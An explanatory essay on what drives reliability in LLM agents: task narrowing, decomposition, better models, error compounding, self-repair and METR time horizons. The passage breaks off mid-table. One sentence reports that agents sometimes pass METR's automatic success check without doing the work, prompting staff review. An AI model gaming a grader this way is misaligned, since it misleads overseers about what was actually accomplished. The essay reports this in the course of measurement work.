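# Narrower tasks or better models: what drives near-term progress in LLM agents

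## What an LLM agent is and two ways to make one more reliable

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and run research experiments. Agents can do many of these tasks some of the time but far fewer nearly every time, so an employer who cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail has to check them all.

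Developers can make an agent more reliable in two ways. The first is to change the task, either by narrowing it or by splitting it into pieces and checking each one. The second is to switch to a model that makes fewer mistakes. Most working agents have benefited from both, so it is hard to say how much each has contributed, and harder to forecast how much each will add.

### The loop, in one refund

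Developers call the software around the model its scaffold, or harness. It supplies the tools, the instructions and the record of what has happened so far, and it manages the loop in which the model uses the tools. It usually has a rule for stopping, such as a maximum number of steps. The scaffold can be simple. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of how well agents perform from the nonprofit METR, reports each result for a model and its scaffold together.

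An LLM agent might handle refunds for an online shop. This example follows the retail half of the *τ-bench* test (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written store policy. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a second language model plays the customer. At each step the agent can either call one tool or send one message. It might need 20 steps to help a customer return items from two different orders.

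| Steps | What the agent does | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Asks for an email address, searches for the account, finds nothing, asks for a name and postcode, searches again | Opens another customer's account |
| 5–9 | Reads the profile, asks what the customer wants to return, reads both orders, asks which of two similar shirts they mean | Overlooks that one order has not arrived |
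| 10–13 | Asks where the money should go, turns down a card that is not on file, adds up each refund | Gets a total wrong |
| 14–17 | For each order, lists the return, asks for a yes and files it | Files one item when the shop allows one return per order |
| 18–20 | Reads both orders back and explains what happens next | Misses that the second return did not go through |

Only two of the 20 steps change anything in the database. An agent that opens the wrong order at step 7 can notice and open the right one, but a wrong return at step 15 may be final. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed runs of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and attributed 55% of the failures to wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. Another 25% were wrong decisions under the store policy, and in 19% the agent did only part of what the customer had asked for.

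Base model accuracy is how often the underlying model is right on a single step or short task without a scaffold. ("Base model" can also mean a model that has only been through the first stage of training, but not here.) For a single step, this is the step accuracy, p, and the error rate is e = 1 − p. The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task correctly. It can be much lower than p, because small errors add up over 20 steps.

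In the τ-bench experiments, agents sometimes called a tool with the number of an order, item or customer that did not exist. How often they did this depended on both the scaffold and the model. GPT-3.5, an older model, made the error 6.34 times per task when it had to write its actions as plain text, and 2.08 times when it could use function calling, a format for tool calls that the model supports natively. GPT-4o, also with function calling, made it 0.46 times. The better interface therefore cut the error rate by a factor of about three, and the better model cut it by a further factor of about four and a half. The two effects are not fully separate, since support for function calling is itself a property of the model.

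### Three meanings of "narrowing"

People who recommend a narrower agent can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean giving the agent fewer kinds of task. The refund agent could handle only returns of delivered orders, while staff or other software handle exchanges, cancellations and address changes. Anthropic's guide describes a common version called routing, in which a first step sorts customers' messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, each with its own instructions and tools.

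This works because an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In the retail test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight tries was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would have been only about 2%. The agent must therefore have been very likely to complete some tasks and very likely to fail others. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business that can identify the tasks the agent always fails, and stop assigning them to it, raises the success rate without changing the model.

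Narrowing can also mean limiting the agent's permissions, or how much it does before a person checks its work. The refund agent might issue refunds of up to $100 and pass larger ones to an employee. It might have to stop after 30 actions, the limit Yao and colleagues set. The tools enforce some limits, as when the τ-bench shop's software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, whatever the model writes. Other limits are only written in the policy, so they depend on the model following them. Recent tests score whether agents stay within their limits. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business records, marks a forbidden action as a failure even when the tool blocked it. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the correct outcome in 34 of the 132 customer-service cases is escalation, so an agent that tried to resolve every case itself would fail about a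 quarter of them.

A limit of this kind makes mistakes less harmful, or involves a person in the steps where serious mistakes happen, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate at each step.

The third meaning is decomposition, which is splitting one task into subtasks that run separately and may each be checked. The five rows of the table could become five separate calls to a model, with ordinary code between them to check that the account matches the name, the order has arrived and the total equals the sum of the prices. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining and says it trades speed for accuracy by making each call's job easier. The customer still gets the whole service. But someone has to know beforehand how to split the task, and the split may not suit a customer who changes their mind at step 16.

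The first two meanings together make up scope restriction, which complicates any comparison because it changes what the agent attempts. Suppose an older agent hands 40 of every 100 customers to staff and gets 95% of the other 60 right, so it completes 57 refunds and gets three wrong. A newer agent with no restrictions completes 80 and gets 20 wrong. Many shops would deploy the older agent even though the newer one is more capable.

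Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point in general terms: a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", the range of conditions it can cope with. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of releases had raised accuracy much more than reliability. They define reliability as consistency between runs, tolerance of small changes in wording or tools, and confidence that matches results. Their measure of consistent outcomes gives full marks to an agent that fails the same task every time, which makes sense because a shop can plan around a failure it can predict.

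### From AutoGPT to the end of 2026

The first popular LLM agents had almost no restrictions. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. Fortune (2023) reported that such software could plan and carry out a campaign to win Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business.

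Both programs relied on decomposition. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts how they gave GPT-4 a goal, such as a seven-day meal plan, asked it for a to-do list and had it work through the items one at a time. The lists were usually reasonable, but GPT-4 would make a small early mistake, fail to correct it and become more confused as it went on. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting the first task and never got to the second. The investment firm Sequoia Capital noticed agents repeating the same task in a loop and attributed this partly to how little outside feedback the agents got. Most users had given up on the programs by the end of 2023.

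An early essay, *On AutoGPT*, predicted that tinkering with these programs would soon show what was hard for the model and "which things only require the right scaffolding". AutoGPT's stall did not settle the question, because its model was weak by later standards, its range of goals was unlimited, and it had few checks on its subtasks. Any of these could have caused the stall.

The software company StackBlitz provides a cleaner comparison. In early 2024 it tried to build a product that would write a whole application from a customer's description, but gave up because the models' code was not accurate enough. It tried again in mid-2024 with a new generation of models and succeeded, and the product became Bolt.new. Understanding AI connects the change to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. This account relies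 on one chief executive's recollection, and Bolt.new had a much narrower purpose than AutoGPT. Still, the company and the idea stayed the same while the model changed, so this is fairly good evidence that the product had needed a better model.

Builders did not return to open-ended agents everywhere when models improved. By then, people were using "agent" to mean different things. In a blog note that shares its title with Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who used the term assumed everyone else shared their definition. The guide, published in December 2024, drew a still-useful distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, a developer's code sets the order of the steps in advance, and the model works within that order. In an agent, the model decides what to do next. The refund system is a workflow if code always runs the identity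 check, then the eligibility check, then the payment. It is an agent if the model can go back to the order history because the customer has just mentioned a second parcel. Anthropic advised developers to choose the simplest design that worked, using workflows for well-defined tasks and agents only for problems whose steps nobody could predict.

Agents at the end of 2026 can do far more. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR usually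 measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Success still depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. The two jobs presumably differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure what limiting agents to certain tasks would achieve on its own, but it does suggest how much a company can gain by choosing which work to hand over. Agents do worse still when success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated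 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the results useful.

### What there is to explain

The question is how much of the improvement in agents' reliability over the next few months or years will come from narrower or better-divided tasks, and how much from better models. A related question is whether one approach can substitute for the other or whether their effects multiply.

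Suppose the refund agent fails in 40 of 100 cases. Either checked stages or a newer model alone would reduce that to 20. The result of using both depends on how much the mistakes they remove overlap. 20 failures remain if both remove the same mistakes, 10 if each halves the failures the other leaves, and none if they remove entirely different mistakes.

When the two effects multiply, counting failures gives more credit to whichever change comes first, because it removes 20 failures and the second removes 10. Using ratios avoids this, since each change halves the error rate in either order. The example of AutoGPT suggests another possibility, that decomposition helps very little until the model can do the individual pieces, and a good deal after that.

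An agent's scope also changes. If a new model halves the failure rate, a manager may let the agent handle exchanges as well, or raise the refund limit, until the failure rate returns to its old level. The success rate then shows no progress, although the agent is doing much more. A sensible measure of dependability therefore has to count how much work an agent does at a failure rate its owner will accept.

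The two drivers imply different timing. A better model reaches thousands of agents soon after its release, and forecasters can extend the trend from past releases. Narrowing a task or adding checks helps one job at a time, because someone has to write the rules and build the tools for each job, such as handling refunds for a particular shop.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort that goes into prompts, tools and scaffolds to get the most out of a given model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software problems, it predicted 54% success by January 2026 with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. It predicted that agents would reach 90% in March 2026 with high elicitation and 22 months later, in January 2028, with low elicitation. Scaffolds don't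 explain the whole gap, because the low-elicitation forecast also left out the gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

METR describes its test tasks as self-contained and well-specified, which means somebody narrowed them before the agent started. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmark scores imply, at 80% success, with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even if the gap were a quarter of that size, a forecast based only on model scores would be a poor guide to when a particular employer can stop checking the agent's work.

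## How small error rates add up over a long task

Suppose the refund agent gets each of its 20 steps right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the refund. If mistakes are independent of each other, the agent gets the first two steps right in 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, of attempts, and all 20 in 0.98^20, or 67%. It would therefore get about a third of the shop's refunds wrong.

### Steps times errors

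For a task of n steps and a step accuracy of p,

task success rate = p^n

To find the longest task that an agent can finish at some chosen success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number of steps the horizon length. It resembles METR's time horizon but counts steps rather than hours of human work.

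When the error rate e is small, ln(p) is very close to −e, and both formulas become simpler:

task success rate ≈ exp(−n·e)

H_s ≈ ln(1/s) / e

The success rate now depends only on n·e, the number of steps times the error rate, which is the average number of mistakes per attempt. Halving either one therefore has the same effect. An agent with p = 0.99 completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Shortening the task to 50 steps raises that to about 61%, as does keeping all 100 steps and switching to a model with p = 0.995.

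But the task has to get shorter. Running the same 100 steps as two batches of 50 gives a success rate of 0.61 × 0.61, which is still 37%. Splitting helps only if something catches the mistakes between batches or someone else takes over one of the batches.

| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | none |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
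| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Most employers care most about the last column. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the longest feasible task about 69 times shorter. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent needs an error rate near 1 in 10,000 steps. An agent that errs on 1% of steps would have to narrow its task to a single step to reach 99% success without becoming more accurate.

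### Doom or compounding gains

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in a debate at New York University in March 2023 to argue that LLMs become less reliable as their answers get longer. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each one back in before choosing the next. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun repeated the argument at Harvard a year later, and in his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

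Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue that a model whose scores on short questions have almost stopped rising may still be getting much better at long tasks. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.905 lengthens the 50% horizon by less than half a step, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 69 steps. As p approaches 1, the gain in horizon from a small improvement grows as 1/(1 − p)². They cite METR's 2025 finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, that pace requires only that the error rate halve every seven months. For a model that starts at 99% accuracy on a short test, this means gains of half a percentage point, then a quarter, then an eighth.

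Both sides agree that at any fixed e, a long enough task will fail, and that lowering e far enough will make any given task succeed. They disagree about how hard each halving of e will be, which the algebra can't settle. Improving from 99% to 99.5%, for example, means eliminating half of the mistakes the model still makes, which is harder than "half a percentage point" makes it sound.

Both readings also depend on assumptions that may be false. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate stays constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the derivation, then ran experiments that undermined them. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.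 An early reply in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputed the assumption that errors can't be repaired. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake, and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as the text gets longer.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues built a task so simple that any failure had to come from its length. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the plan.

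The researchers ran seven open-weight models 100 times each and allowed no written reasoning before the answer. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and three were from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. By the horizon formula, that is an average accuracy of around 95% per step.

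Larger models lasted for many more turns. Since the task required no extra knowledge, this is good evidence that better models don't just know more. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of them, even over long runs. They struggled to carry a total forward while doing something else.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant. Two possible causes were the growing length of the model's input and the model's own earlier mistakes in that input. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

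With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models. The largest models tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute this to language models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a column of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

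Thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason well in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck their work helped the Gemma models until the rechecking filled the context window. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did no harm, but an agent halfway through editing a file can't ignore its earlier work.

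Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words in one turn and searched for the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. If the formula held, GPT-5's result would imply one uncorrected error in about 10,000 steps, the rate needed to complete a 100-step task 99% of the time. But the task was addition, with 20 to 50 trials per model, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

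### Newer models and the cost of a bad record

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests show that their successors still do worse on longer tasks, though none repeats the running-sum test on the latest models. *LongCoT* has 2,500 expert-written problems. Leading models can manage the individual steps, but GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems at the benchmark's release. In October 2026 *ExeWorldBench*, which tests models on writing code for working 3D worlds, reported that scores for GPT-6 Astra and for Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold dropped to about a fifth of their short-task level at 13 steps. Fable 5.1 without that scaffold dropped sharply at around five steps, and GPT-6 Astra held up best in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. So the scaffold can change how fast performance decays, as well as where it starts.

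Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, ran the test closest to the running sum. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a standard checksum, by hand through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were right, which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per step. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Counting those as failures lowers the estimate to about 99.2%, but that may be unfair because some were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted.

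The errors were spread across the 196 calls more unevenly than a constant error rate would produce. Nearly half of the unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation.

The finding that thinking cures self-conditioning has held up less well. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts to 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The models tended to repeat the structure of the earlier mistake, and telling them that the attempt was wrong did not fully prevent this. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports losses of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their input contained mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning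 models, though far more accurate, were also more likely to err after earlier errors. This result is only a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both the early and late errors.

Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar to self-conditioning had happened in roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure was for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

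Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested self-conditioning experimentally on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failures took up at least 40% of the record. The researchers then paused runs partway, inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the agent continue. This lowered success by 4 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, and the failed actions lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more. Most of the gap between 40.1% and 6.7% therefore probably reflects harder tasks. In this setting, self-conditioning has a real but modest effect on a small model after only a few failures.

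Accuracy can also fall because later steps are harder. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B 20 times on a 400-entry ledger. The model had to number each entry, add two figures in it and flag its code if it had appeared before, and Serval scored each part separately. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its addition stayed about as accurate throughout. But its chance of a first mistake in spotting repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200, from 0.19% to 1.1% per step.

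The model made errors on repeats 5 or 40 entries apart no more often late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or more entries apart, which could only occur later, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as familiar. In a follow-up run to step 200, Serval planted a wrong entry number, and the model kept counting from it in all 20 runs. When Serval reminded the model of the true number before each message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

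A single p for a whole task averages over different kinds of work, and for some of them the success rate hardly falls as the task gets longer. Anyone shortening the refund agent's job would benefit from knowing which of its 20 steps resemble the counter and which resemble the search for repeats.

### Agents repair many of their mistakes

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how agents repair their own errors. They collected 1,259 runs of agents using web browsers and office software and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of the errors, slightly more than half, without help. In desktop tasks, the typical repair took two steps, although one took 78.

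If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes

task success rate ≈ exp(−n·e·(1 − c))

and repairing half the errors is worth as much as halving the error rate. Repair seems to improve with the model. On the same set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors to begin with, about 1.0 per run against 1.9. Together these gains cut unrepaired errors from about 1.05 per run to 0.35, a factor of three, where a count of raw errors would show a factor of two. The comparison is a little rough because Duan and colleagues discarded more of the older model's runs when they cleaned the data.

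Runs in which the agent repaired every error succeeded 60.0% of the time. Runs in which it repaired only some succeeded 18.0% of the time, no better than the 20.6% for runs with no repairs. One unrepaired error can evidently undo the benefit of fixing the others, which is consistent with the simple formula. But about a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded, so some errors must have been harmless.

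Models correct their mistakes more reliably when they have an outside check, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. The survey also concludes that without one, models do not reliably correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. If the refund agent mistypes an order number, the shop's software returns an error and the agent can try again. But no error appears when the agent picks the wrong one of two similar shirts, so the mistake goes unreported until the customer complains.

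Because agents can repair mistakes, the n in the formula counts the steps that have to come out right in the end, not every action an agent takes. Extra steps for searching, checking and retrying can raise the success rate. On long web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 44.5% of the time with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. The higher limit could not have helped if every extra step were just another chance to fail for good.

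### Smooth decay and sudden collapse

The formula predicts geometric decay, meaning that each additional step multiplies the success rate by the same factor. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) looked for this pattern in 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 dependent steps. The tasks were updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, editing a string, and calling a tool repeatedly to follow a hidden chain. A geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

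That supports the formula as a first approximation, but Mittal's other results fit it poorly. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. On the hidden chain, the most agent-like of the tasks, success fell more abruptly than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. Geometric decay from 87% at eight steps would give 76% at 16. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs at each length, but chance alone could hardly explain so large a gap.

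Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100 from an average step accuracy of 0.61. These projections are unreliable, because 0.61^8 is only about 2%. The models tested are also old or small by late-2026 standards. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Success rates may decline in a similar pattern for current models, but they almost certainly don't collapse at the same task lengths.

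Many scaffolds save money by trimming the context, the text a model is given at each step. Mittal compared a full history with a shortened one that carried forward a summary of the current state, and found that success fell faster with the shortened history. Sinha and colleagues had found the opposite with Gemma 3 12B, which kept its running sum correct for longer when it was given only the most recent turns.

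The results probably differ because the trimming removed different things. Continuing a sum requires only the latest total, so dropping older turns removed only old mistakes. Mittal's tasks could depend on details from further back, and he explains his result by the loss of the model's own earlier reasoning. Other experiments fit this account. When Wang and colleagues deleted a failed action from the ALFWorld record, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points, whereas Pai and Xian found that their agent's performance collapsed when they deleted its reasoning between calls. A scaffold that removes errors but keeps the model's reasoning should therefore do better than one that only keeps the text short.

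In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created the HORIZON benchmark to test whether performance declines similarly in different kinds of work as tasks get longer. It has more than 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They lengthened tasks in stages by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, and their main comparison plots GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with three repetitions of each task set.

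In all four fields, success dropped sharply past a certain length. Web agents collapsed after very few extensions, operating-system and database agents lasted longer, and robotics agents declined steeply from the start. For joined tasks, this is worse than multiplying the success rates of single tasks would suggest. An agent that completes 80% of single tasks should complete 64% of pairs and 51% of triples, which is a steady decline with no sudden drop.

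The points where the collapses occurred are less informative than they look, because one extension involves different amounts of work in different fields. An extension might add one or two permission checks in an operating system and two or three filters in a database. Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because planning errors and forgotten instructions account for many of the failures. Results from two models of roughly the same generation can't establish that, since a new model might well plan better and forget less.

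The remaining assumption is independence, and its failure can make long tasks look easier. An agent's failures cluster in certain tasks, as GPT-4o's results on the retail test showed. If half of an agent's tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%, it succeeds 52% of the time at 100 steps, against the 35% that its average error rate would suggest. At 400 steps it succeeds 34% of the time, against a predicted 1.5%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy half. A decay curve drawn from a mixture of tasks can therefore flatten even if the success rate on each task decays geometrically, which makes the survival curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data harder to interpret.

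### When halving the steps and halving the errors differ

When the error rate rises during a task, halving the number of steps helps more than halving the error rate, because it removes the later steps, where errors are most likely. In Serval's ledger, 7 of the 20 runs had misjudged a repeat by step 200, and 19 had done so by step 400. Stopping at step 200 would have left 13 clean runs, compared with about five if the error rate had been halved over all 400 steps.

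A shorter run has a drawback here, because whoever takes over at step 201 needs the list of codes from the first half to recognise repeats. Many office tasks have the same problem, and handing over the right information is another step that can go wrong.

When an agent makes more errors on some tasks than on others, choosing which tasks to give it can matter more than how long they are. In the example with two halves, giving the error-prone half to staff would raise the agent's success rate at 100 steps from 52% to 90%.

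The ability to repair errors strengthens the case for better models over narrower tasks. If only unrepaired errors ruin a task, upgrading from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped as much as cutting the task to a third of its length. But repair doesn't help with steps that can't be undone, such as filing a tax return. For those, only a lower error rate or a check beforehand will help.

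## How long a task agents can finish, and how reliably

The formula for long tasks requires a count of steps, but real jobs rarely have a fixed number. One programmer might fix a bug in 12 actions while another takes 60. METR instead measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and its time horizons have become the best-known record of how fast agents are improving. They are mainly evidence about better models, because METR gives every model the same tasks within one version of the test, so growth in the horizon there can't come from narrower tasks.

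METR publishes the length of task that an agent completes 50% or 80% of the time, but few businesses would leave an agent unsupervised at either rate. Estimating the task length for a 99% success rate requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer, and reasonable assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of about 17.

### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that would take a person between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies to 30 times its original speed takes eight hours.

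Kwa and colleagues first hired professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks. They timed more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human timings for them.

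Agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs because agents sometimes pass this check without doing the work.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the task's length in human time, and the fitted values of h and β are those that bring the curve closest to the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

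The 80% horizon is the task length on this curve at which the odds of success are four to one, or h divided by 4^(1/β). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that both horizons come from the same fit, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.8. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

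A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each job, and someone who already knew the code would often have been quicker.

METR counts work as a long task only if nobody could easily divide it. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The jobs that are easiest to divide therefore never appear as long tasks, and an agent may complete far more of such a job than its time horizon suggests.

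### From seven months to under four

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, a reasoning model released a year later, did this in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets aren't strictly comparable because o1 was failing on harder tasks, but part of the longer horizon seems to come from agents getting stuck less often.

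In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Some of that difference came from the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

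METR had calculated those figures by misapplying regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from matching noise in the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction, made in March, cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. The doubling times published in January were therefore too short, probably by a few percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon in the January release, the estimate fell from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 55 minutes.

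Its successor, Opus 4.6, arrived two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts that this had already exceeded at least one forecast for the whole of 2026. By then the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

The update of 20 November 2026 added longer and harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. (Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment.)

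| Measurement | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 170 | 207 days since 2019 | 110 minutes |
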